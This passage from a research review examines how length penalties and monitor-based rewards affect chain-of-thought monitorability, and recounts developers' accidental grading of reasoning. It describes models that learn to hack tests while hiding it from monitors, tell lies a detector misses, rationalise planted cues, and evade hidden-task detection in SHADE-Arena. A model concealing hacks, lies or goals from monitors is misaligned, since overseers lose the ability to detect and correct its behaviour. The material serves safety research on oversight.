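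That exponent is an average and may be wrong for this model, but it would have to be about −1 for length alone to explain the whole rise after 200 steps. The change therefore looks real. However, the compressed model still did not follow more than 90% of the instructions, so it is far from having full control over its reasoning.

### Whether shorter reasoning is less informative

The case against compressing a model's reasoning rests on three premises: a length penalty removes text, some of that text carried information about the output, and a monitor needed that information. The first is undisputed, and the GPT-OSS-120B experiment supports the second, though less strongly than the many falling scores suggest.

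The scores remained high in absolute terms. On GPQA-Diamond, the median chain lost 70% of its tokens, while average coverage fell by 12% and was still 81% of the maximum. By the judge's scoring, then, a reader did not need most of the removed tokens. Length also predicts coverage poorly across tasks. Compressed chains on MMLU-Pro had a median of 89 tokens and scored higher than the uncompressed GPQA-Diamond chains, which were ten times as long. Presumably many MMLU-Pro questions need only a line or two of reasoning.

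The same comparison partly addresses another concern, that the judge may give longer answers higher scores. It can't be scoring length alone, or the short MMLU-Pro chains would have scored badly. But it could still score the longer of two chains on the same question higher because of its length, and the experiment depends on comparisons of that kind. To test this, people could shorten some chains by hand, keeping every necessary step, and see whether the judge's scores fell.

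The AIME figures have a different problem, because the training also damaged the model's mathematics, lowering accuracy by 19 percentage points. Emmons and colleagues had scored only correct answers, but Anwar and colleagues averaged over all the chains, so some of the fall in coverage may just reflect a larger share of failed attempts. The comparison is cleaner on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by only about three points. Coverage still fell there, by 0.134 compared with 0.370 on AIME.

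Compression can do less damage than this. *DLER* (2025) reports that training on small datasets shortened responses by 55% but reduced accuracy on some tasks, which it attributes to a lack of data. Selectively merging the new weights with the old ones recovered the accuracy and kept a 47% reduction in length. GPQA-main contains only a few hundred questions, so too little data may also have caused the damage to GPT-OSS-120B.

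The penalty itself could also be responsible. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, analyzes a similar reward. Once the model does well enough on a problem, a correct attempt earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct attempt and 0.5 if it is longer, and a wrong attempt earns 0. If a share p of the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.75p. When p is above two-thirds, a long correct attempt earns less than the average, so training makes it less likely, even if its reasoning is sound.

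At first, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 35.9% to 43.9%, with a median of 1,122 tokens. With a length budget of 1,240 tokens, GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell to 34.3%, and accuracy on the HMMT mathematics competition fell from 42.4% to 24.2%. *Think Twice* attributes the decline to pressure against valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. Li and colleagues' penalty also makes long correct solutions less likely, but only on problems where every attempt succeeded.

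Anwar and colleagues also ran a test that needs no judge, using Du and colleagues' resampling method to look for consequential stretches of reasoning. Before compression, 41.9% of the GPQA-Diamond chains contained at least one such stretch (95% interval 34.8% to 49.0%), and afterwards 37.4% did (30.8% to 43.9%). The intervals overlap widely, so the difference of nine chains out of 198 could easily be due to chance. Compressed chains also averaged 24 sentences instead of 71, which left fewer stretches to test.

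This result still carries some weight. If training had removed only padding, a larger share of the remaining stretches should have been consequential. The share instead fell from 29.0% to 26.4%, which suggests that useful and useless stretches disappeared at similar rates. The intervals are again wide, but this doesn't fit well with the judge's view that most of the missing text was dispensable.

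### Tests with an actual monitor

The third premise, that monitors need what compression removes, has had a more direct test. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on competition mathematics. They compared three ways of applying length pressure:

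- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit before scoring it, so responses that are already short feel no pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty is the one from Kimi k1.5.

They then planted influences in the prompts and asked a monitor to detect them from the reasoning alone. In one test, the model saw information about the user's political views, then gave advice on a question such as whether clean-energy tax credits are good policy. Compression did almost no harm to detection in this test. No trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below that of its original version, even when the chains were up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer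 to it. This takes only a sentence, so it fits in a very short chain.

The other test used medical exam questions containing a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most of the model's colleagues believe a certain wrong answer is correct. Most of the compressed models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

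These failures took two forms, omission and rationalisation. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the misleading sentence. The monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with its own medical reasoning, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

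Models lost more monitorability the more training shortened their reasoning relative to its original length, with a correlation of 0.68. Absolute length predicted the loss less well. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. This may be because a model that is naturally brief already has a short way of mentioning what influenced it, while a model pushed far below its usual length has to leave something out. Measured relative to original length, GPT-OSS-120B's 70% reduction on GPQA-Diamond was heavy compression, and milder training might have done much less harm.

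Earlier studies had disagreed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to hack the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, which may have helped them evade the count. *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. Each study tested only one penalty, so both results could be right if the loss of monitorability depends on how much pressure the penalty puts on a particular model.

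Models' reasoning can also become less informative without any length penalty. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit a badly designed reward. On coding tasks, the monitor detected the exploit when the chain of thought stayed long and included a draft of the solution, but did badly when the reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases. On a writing task, some models wrote up to three times the word limit in their instructions, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Longer reasoning of this kind would not have helped a reader who took it at face value.

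*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable, but it is hard to infer from this how a length penalty affects monitorability. A model may write a long chain because the task requires it, because the user requested more reasoning effort, or because training did not push it to write less. Only an experiment that changes the length penalty and keeps the rest of the training the same can isolate the penalty's effect.

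### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found more damage when they measured faithfulness. They gave other language models a question and the tested model's answer, and asked them to predict the tested model's answer to a similar question, first without its chain of thought and then with it. The score is the improvement in the predictors' accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. For the original Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.9% with it, a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, or a score of 38.4%.

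Training significantly lowered this score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Olmo3-7B's score roughly halved with L1. But the group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so large reductions in length don't always lower the score.

In most of the settings where the faithfulness score fell, less consistent answers accounted for over half of the drop. On a diabetes prediction task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others. Its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor, which made its answers easy to predict. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, the reasoning still described glucose as the main risk, but the model predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose.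 The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all 15 settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

Much of this loss may reflect inconsistency between runs rather than weaker coupling. If a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, its reasoning about one patient is a poor guide to its answer about another. Its reasoning in a given run could still predict its answer in that run, which is usually what matters for monitoring. Some information did disappear from the text, though. When changing the patient changed the model's answer, the original models' reasoning already misled the predictors slightly, and training made this worse by 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings.

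Compression can also change how often a model misbehaves. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of several models with shortened reasoning. An L1 version of Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%, and completed more of the harmful tasks in a test of agents. Its accuracy on a multilingual exam rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the drop in safety. Other ways of shortening the same model's reasoning reduced safety less, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the method matters more than brevity. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, compressed models were no more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but several gave more weight to the misleading medical cues.

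These results come mostly from short tasks, but developers particularly want to monitor agents that work for hours. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a hidden objective to a complicated agent task. In preliminary trials, even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough for the researchers to measure anything. Someone would need to run the test on a system like Li and colleagues' coding agent, which used two-thirds fewer tokens after compression.

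## Rewarding reasoning that satisfies a monitor

A length penalty ignores what the reasoning contains, so any harm it does to monitoring is a side effect. A developer can also act on the content directly, by making a monitor's verdict part of the reward. With z for the chain of thought and o for the output, as before, training then increases

reward = task score(o) − λ × flag(z)

Here flag(z) is 1 if the monitor flags unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a flag.

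Rewarding reasoning that satisfies a monitor is tempting because a monitor often catches cheating that the task score misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites evidence that such training can raise task performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour. It also gives another motive, that companies may face legal pressure to avoid showing incriminating reasoning.

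### Two ways to avoid a flag

The penalty depends on what the model writes, so a model can avoid it either by dropping the unwanted behaviour, as the developer wants, or by no longer mentioning it.

Suppose a coding model can always pass its tests by hacking them, while its honest code passes 40% of the time. The monitor flags 90% of the hacks that the reasoning mentions, but only 10% of those it doesn't. The monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest code. The table shows the average reward for each kind of attempt.

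| | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Hack, mentioned | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Without a penalty, mentioning a hack doesn't reduce the model's reward. At λ = 0.5, a mentioned hack still earns more than honest code. At λ = 1, honest code earns more than a mentioned hack, as the developer wanted, but an unmentioned hack earns three times as much as honest code. Raising λ further doesn't help, because the monitor flags unmentioned hacks exactly as often as honest code, so the penalty lowers both rewards equally and the gap between them stays at 0.6.

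Training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes. Suppose the model starts out mentioning nearly all its hacks. At λ = 1, most groups of attempts then contain both honest code and hacks that the model mentions. The honest code scores better on average, so hacking becomes rarer. This continues until the model happens to hack without mentioning it. That attempt scores well, and the update makes both hacking and not mentioning it more likely. Flags become rarer both before and after this point, so a developer who watches only the flags will see what looks like steady improvement.

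If honest code passed 95% of the time, the unmentioned hack would earn only 0.05 more than honest code. The model would gain nothing by concealing the hack if better tests stopped it from earning reward. With a better monitor that flagged 40% of unmentioned hacks, honest code would earn the most once λ exceeded 2. A strong penalty can therefore work if the monitor flags concealed hacks more often than it flags honest code, but not if it flags both at the same rate.

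The model's incentive to hack also depends on whether it needs to write its plan down. If hacks succeeded only 30% of the time without a written plan, unmentioned hacks would earn less reward than honest code at every value of λ. But fitting code to a couple of known test cases takes little planning, so a lower success rate for unplanned hacks gives no protection against some of the most common ones.

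### The first experiments at OpenAI

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that started this line of work, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model as a coding agent on tasks where it could pass the tests without writing working code. GPT-4o, a less capable model, checked the agent's chain of thought for plans to do this, and its verdict became part of the reward.

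Light pressure from the training made the agent hack somewhat less and do better on the real task. Under strong pressure, it kept hacking but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer caught it. Baker and colleagues had a separate way of checking whether the code was a hack, without which they could have mistaken the concealed hacking for success. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that Baker and colleagues used this check only for evaluation.

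### A smaller model on coding, mathematics and proofs

Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment in the information theory paper with much smaller models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for coding and mathematics, and a coding version of the same model to translate theorems into the proof language Lean. The monitor was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Each task had a flaw that the model could exploit. In the coding task, the model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, while a third, hidden test checked for a general solution. The mathematics grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The Lean grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem would pass. The researchers made the hacks easy to find by first fine-tuning the coding model on a few examples of test hacking and by putting hints in the mathematics prompt.

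The coding runs followed the two phases described above. The model hacked less for about 400 steps, then went back to hacking with reasoning that the monitor accepted. These results are averages over three training runs.

The results on mathematics and Lean are harder to attribute to the monitor, because the reasoning became misleading even when the reward came from the task alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward sped this up and made it worse. It also slowed the increase in hacking, so the pressure had some of the intended effect. The coding task gives the clearest evidence that monitor pressure can cause concealment, since Anwar and colleagues report no comparable collapse there from the task reward alone.

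In these runs, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward also raised average coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 on coding and from 2.13 to 3.27 on mathematics, although the monitor's accuracy got worse. Coverage barely changed on Lean, and legibility stayed near 4 throughout. Reasoning that reads like an honest solution may well satisfy a coverage judge. A developer who tracked only coverage and legibility would have concluded that training against the monitor had improved the reasoning.

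The estimated coupling was a better warning sign. On coding, it fell along with the monitor's accuracy, and the correlation between the two averaged 0.84 over successive stretches of training. The correlation was weaker on mathematics (0.48) and close to zero on Lean.

### The policy that hid almost every hack

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues reused the coding setup to produce a badly degraded model for a later repair experiment. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 782 problems, using a reward that included both the task score and the monitor's verdict. They kept the copy that hacked most often at the end of training and gave it 192 new problems, four times each.

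| Result on 768 attempts | Attempts | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 663 (86.3%) | 9 (1.4%) |
| Everything else | 105 (13.7%) | 3 (2.9%) |

The monitor flagged a smaller share of the hacks than of the other attempts, though with only three false alarms, that difference could be chance. Its g-mean² works out to about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for flagging attempts by coin toss.

A "hack" here means code that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. This definition includes some unintentional bugs, which a monitor should not flag, but they are unlikely to make up most of the 663 because the problems are basic Python exercises.

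These figures show that training against a monitor can produce a model whose hacks that monitor almost never catches, but not how bad the result usually is, because Anwar and colleagues chose the run with the highest hacking rate out of three. A high hacking rate probably goes with good concealment. When flags reduce reward, a model can hack in most of its attempts and still earn a high reward only if most of its hacks go unflagged. The other two copies, which hacked less, may therefore also have been easier to monitor.

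A monitor's catch rate can also be low without monitor pressure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the monitor flagged only 18% of hacks on average, although no reward depended on the reasoning. Attributing a low catch rate to monitor pressure therefore requires a comparison run with the task reward alone. The monitor in that paper was a 7-billion-parameter model that saw only the chain of thought, so a stronger monitor, or one that could also read the code, might have caught many of the hacks it missed.

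### When the model becomes honest instead

Cundy and Gleave looked for the conditions that lead a model to give up a behaviour and those that lead it to hide the behaviour. Their detector used a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a chat response was a lie. Although this differs from monitoring a chain of thought, the same two outcomes were possible.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which the model has been told an awkward fact. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie it caught was worth −1. Simulated human raters tended to prefer the answers with higher values, and a reward model then learned from those preferences.

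If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever t is above one third, so by this calculation even a mediocre detector should produce an honest model. But models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's recall was below roughly 70%. Indiscriminate lying would have earned an average of −0.1 at 70% recall. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed instead of lying indiscriminately.

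So a detector's recall before training may be a poor guide to its recall afterwards. But better detectors did lead to more honest models. One model lied in 8% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, while another lied 93% of the time after training with a detector that caught 57%.

The strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy also made a large difference. With the detector's recall at about 70%, a strong enough penalty brought lying down towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. Whether the model learned from its own attempts made a large difference too. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs, kept lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model trained with GRPO gets direct feedback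 on which of its own answers fool the detector.

These findings don't transfer easily to reasoning models, because DPO can't simply replace the reinforcement learning used to train them. Cundy and Gleave add that developers now tend to use weaker penalties for moving away from the reference model. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what evades a detector, although lies are easier to detect from larger models' activations.

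### Rewarding a monitor for being right

A developer could reward the model when the monitor judges it correctly, rather than whenever the monitor approves. The model then earns a bonus if the monitor passes an honest attempt or flags a hack. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning under pressure*, and also tested penalising the model when the monitor was correct. The penalty made the monitor less accurate, while the reward gave limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues think this may be because a simple right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

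Anwar and colleagues got better results from a similar reward. They added 1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and subtracted 1 when it was wrong, on top of the task score and the reward for avoiding flags. On coding and mathematics, the monitor remained accurate to the end of training. The earlier example suggests why the combination might work:

| | Accuracy bonus, no flag penalty | Accuracy bonus, λ = 1 |
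|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Hack, mentioned | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bonus removes the advantage of hiding a hack, because the monitor is usually wrong about hacks the reasoning doesn't mention. With the bonus alone, the model does best by hacking openly, but adding the flag penalty makes honest code the best choice. The two studies may also have used the reward for different purposes, and keeping reasoning informative under pressure could be easier than improving undamaged reasoning.

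Accuracy rewards require the developer to know which outputs are hacks. A developer who knew that for every training example could stop rewarding the hacks and apply no reward to the reasoning. Accuracy rewards also cover only the behaviours someone has thought to label, and much of the appeal of reading a chain of thought is that it may reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

### Whether to keep all reward off the reasoning

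OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning of its reasoning models. The company explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that rewarding reasoning for looking aligned could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) similarly recommends that developers across the industry should, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also doesn't recommend publishing internal reasoning, because companies would then feel pressure to tidy it up.

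The best argument for such a rule is that a failed penalty on reasoning is harder to detect than a failed penalty on outputs, which leaves the bad outputs visible. The monitor stops flagging the behaviour even though it continues, and the developer can no longer rely on that monitor as an independent check. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a second monitor that plays no part in training, but this can replace the first only if it doesn't share the same blind spots.

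Nobody knows how much pressure is safe, either. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a rough estimate. If the reasoning accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in the reward, training on a billion attempts would change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 attempts whose reward depended only on the reasoning. This is not an experimental result, but reinforcement learning at the largest companies may be so extensive that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in almost all published experiments on the subject. The review adds that different features of the reasoning probably change at different speeds. Other developers therefore can't infer a safe amount of pressure from the light pressure that helped Baker and colleagues' agent.

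However, a complete ban could have drawbacks, so Korbak and colleagues did not recommend one. They add that supervising reasoning steps could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. Training against a detector also doesn't always lead to evasion, since Cundy and Gleave obtained honest models this way.

*Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, links the danger to conflict between the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the output. A penalty for mentioning hacks conflicts with tests that reward hacks, because the model can avoid the penalty and still earn the reward only by hacking without mentioning it. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language creates no obvious conflict, since a model can work through the same plan, good or bad, in English or Chinese.

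The evidence favours keeping monitor verdicts out of the reward by default. Training against a monitor is most attractive when outputs are hard to check, because checking the reasoning seems easier. But in those cases the developer is also least likely to notice that the model has begun to conceal its behaviour. When outputs are easy to check, the developer can repair the task or penalise bad outputs directly. Careful use is therefore limited to a fairly narrow set of cases, in which someone can thoroughly verify a sample of outputs throughout training, but not all of them. Even then, the monitor would need to keep catching a large share of the bad behaviour after the model had adapted to it.

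Keeping reward off the reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes the same kind of concealment after training with monitors that saw only the output, and Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one rule. OpenAI has nevertheless kept its policy of keeping reward off the reasoning. When it found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several released models, it detected no clear loss of monitorability, but it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would cause one.

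## When developers graded reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid grading their models' reasoning during training. In 2026, both disclosed that they had accidentally shown it to some of their graders. Because these were not planned experiments, there is rarely a matching model trained the same way without the error. But the accidents affected commercial models, and they show how training can put pressure on the reasoning even when a company is trying to prevent it.

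### How reasoning reaches a grader

Large companies use many environments for reinforcement learning. Each has a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and a grader. The software records each attempt as one transcript containing the prompt, the reasoning, any tool calls and the final output. To keep the reasoning from affecting the reward, someone has to remove it before the transcript goes to the grader. If they forget, the grader receives the reasoning too. Nothing crashes and the scores still look plausible, so the mistake can go unnoticed while several models are trained.

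Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers what it calls wild speculation about why this happened more than once at Anthropic. It suggests that many groups were probably building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking that all of them had avoided it.

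Exposed reasoning may affect the reward when the grader is a language model with a marking scheme, but not when it is a program that compares a finished spreadsheet with the correct one. Suppose a model has to copy a figure from a document that it can't open, and in two attempts it enters the same invented number. It admits this in its reasoning for only one attempt, writing, "I can't open this, so I'll guess." A grader that sees only the spreadsheet scores the two attempts equally, but one that also sees the reasoning will probably give the attempt with the admission a lower score. Training then makes candour less likely, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment, although here nobody chose the penalty or knows how large it is.

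### Anthropic's record

The earliest known case is Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*. According to Redwood Research, graders saw this model's reasoning because Anthropic was unclear about whether preventing that was a priority. METR, an independent evaluation group that reviewed the risk report, helped clarify the matter. Anthropic says the report and its reviews supported changes to training meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card clarifying that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

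Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a small technical error that had made the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Both details make the error more worrying than its size suggests, because little training remained that could reverse any effect, and reasoning about a request for a dangerous report may well contain something that a grader would penalise.

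Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had been able to see the reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes belonged to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score responses by how good they seem. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (Redwood later applied the 8% figure to those two models as well, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview.)

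Anthropic also disclosed a related exception to its practice. Some supervised fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that selected those transcripts had access to the reasoning. Such a filter can have an effect similar to a grader's, because the new model learns to imitate only the reasoning that the filter let through.

Anthropic revised the figures again in August, in a risk report covering events up to 15 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates ranging from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and describes them as lower bounds. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was at least twenty times the share in its system card. The estimate for Mythos Preview was lower than in April, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Three other releases had the same problem: Opus 4.7, Opus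 4.8, and the model that Anthropic sells as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

### What it did to Claude's reasoning

In April, Anthropic didn't know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview. It thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets, and one test gave some evidence of this. The SHADE-Arena benchmark gives an agent a hidden task and measures how often it completes the task without the monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, this rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the leak had substantially damaged the model's monitorability,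 although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

The SHADE-Arena result alone can't establish this. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and the release before it, Opus 4.6, had already shown a similar change. Opus 4.6 mentioned the hidden task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic gave both models a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, they escaped detection about equally often. When it switched extended thinking off, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. The newer model had therefore improved mainly at not revealing the hidden task in reasoning that a monitor could read.

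By the August estimate, reasoning was exposed in only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes. That share could still have mattered, particularly late in training, but Anthropic suggested other causes: Opus 4.6 had learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote text resembling its reasoning in its replies to users. If those causes could produce a fall from 74% to 26%, they could also explain some or all of the change in Mythos Preview. Only retraining a model without the leak would separate the leak's effect from that of the other causes.

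People also disagree about whether the graders reacted to the reasoning at all. One reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, argued that the graders had no reason to, because the reward in computer use, office work and science problems should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Someone replied that marking schemes often include general rules of conduct, under which a grader would penalise a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader told to look only for task completion might mark down a model that wrote about cheating.

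The reasoning seems likely to have affected some rewards, because Anthropic confirmed that preference models saw some of it, and such models respond to more than whether a task is complete. But in some of the 8% of episodes that were exposed, the reasoning probably didn't change the reward. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which it did, provided that Anthropic has found all the leaks.

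Anthropic found evidence against one kind of damage in Opus 4.6, information encoded in the wording of its reasoning. It had another model paraphrase the reasoning in 11,000 mathematics transcripts from Opus 4.6's training, which would have destroyed most information hidden in word choice or punctuation. It fine-tuned one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies scored about the same on the 2025 AIME, so the original wording probably hid no reasoning that the model needed. This test can't detect omissions, though, and a grader that penalizes certain statements is more likely to teach a model to leave them out than to encode them.

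Anthropic's overall safety argument depended only partly on the reasoning. In its April update, Anthropic wrote that reading a model's reasoning was not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intent. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

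### How to find exposed reasoning

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort. Noticing it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training should have taken perhaps two weeks. The simplest method is to pick 100 episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received.

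If a fraction p of episodes have exposed reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one such episode is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's figures.

| Model and date of estimate | Exposed episodes | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Mythos Preview, August | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, August | 2.7% | 94% |
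| Opus 4.7, August | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, August | 0.27% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6, August | 0.2% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, February | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Redwood is right that an audit of this size would almost certainly have caught the 8% error, provided the person reading the samples knew the reasoning shouldn't be there. Redwood suspects this wasn't always clear at Anthropic. Smaller leaks are harder to find. At the 0.1% rate Anthropic is reportedly aiming for, a developer would need to check about 3,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of finding an affected one. Since the fault usually lies in particular environments, checking a few episodes from each environment would take less work than sampling the whole run. Redwood also suggests auditing the end of training more closely, because it may have an outsized influence on the final model.

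Redwood's other method tests whether the reasoning affects the reward, and a developer can automate it. The developer changes only the reasoning in a finished episode, then runs the grader on both versions. If the score changes, the grader is using the reasoning. Graders that are language models can give the same transcript different scores on different runs, so the developer has to score each version several times and check whether the difference between versions is larger than the usual variation.

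The result depends on what the developer inserts. A grader that penalises only admissions of cheating will give the same score if neither the original nor the new reasoning contains one. Some of the altered versions should therefore include statements that matter for monitoring, such as a plan to hack the tests or a remark that the model is guessing. Even then, a grader may react to something that nobody thought to insert. Reading the grader's input avoids this problem because it shows whether the grader was given the reasoning, even if the score didn't change.

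A developer could combine the two methods by adding a random string to the reasoning and searching the grader's input for it. This check takes no judgment and can run on every environment before training starts.

### OpenAI's incident

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when a grader has access to the reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found leaks of its own. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had no leaks or had not yet found them.

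OpenAI described the incident in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. This account is based on a review by Redwood Research, whose staff saw an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI gave two main reasons for concluding that this had probably done little harm.

OpenAI found that showing a grader the reasoning barely changed its scores. It compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that couldn't, and the two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions. Any effect of the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the grader's prompt.

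The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the score was unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large effect that would show up in both checks, which was a reasonable fear beforehand, but there could still be a small effect on something that neither check measures.

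### A rare statement that both checks would miss

The reviewer gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, GPT-5.4 Thinking writes in its reasoning that it has misaligned goals and wants power. The grader scores those trajectories worse and grades the others normally. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning its goals, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

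The comparison of graders would probably miss this effect, because the reasoning would change the grade in only ten of 10,000 affected trajectories. The reviewer thinks two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would be 300 disagreements. That count would typically vary by about 17 between samples by chance, so ten more would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

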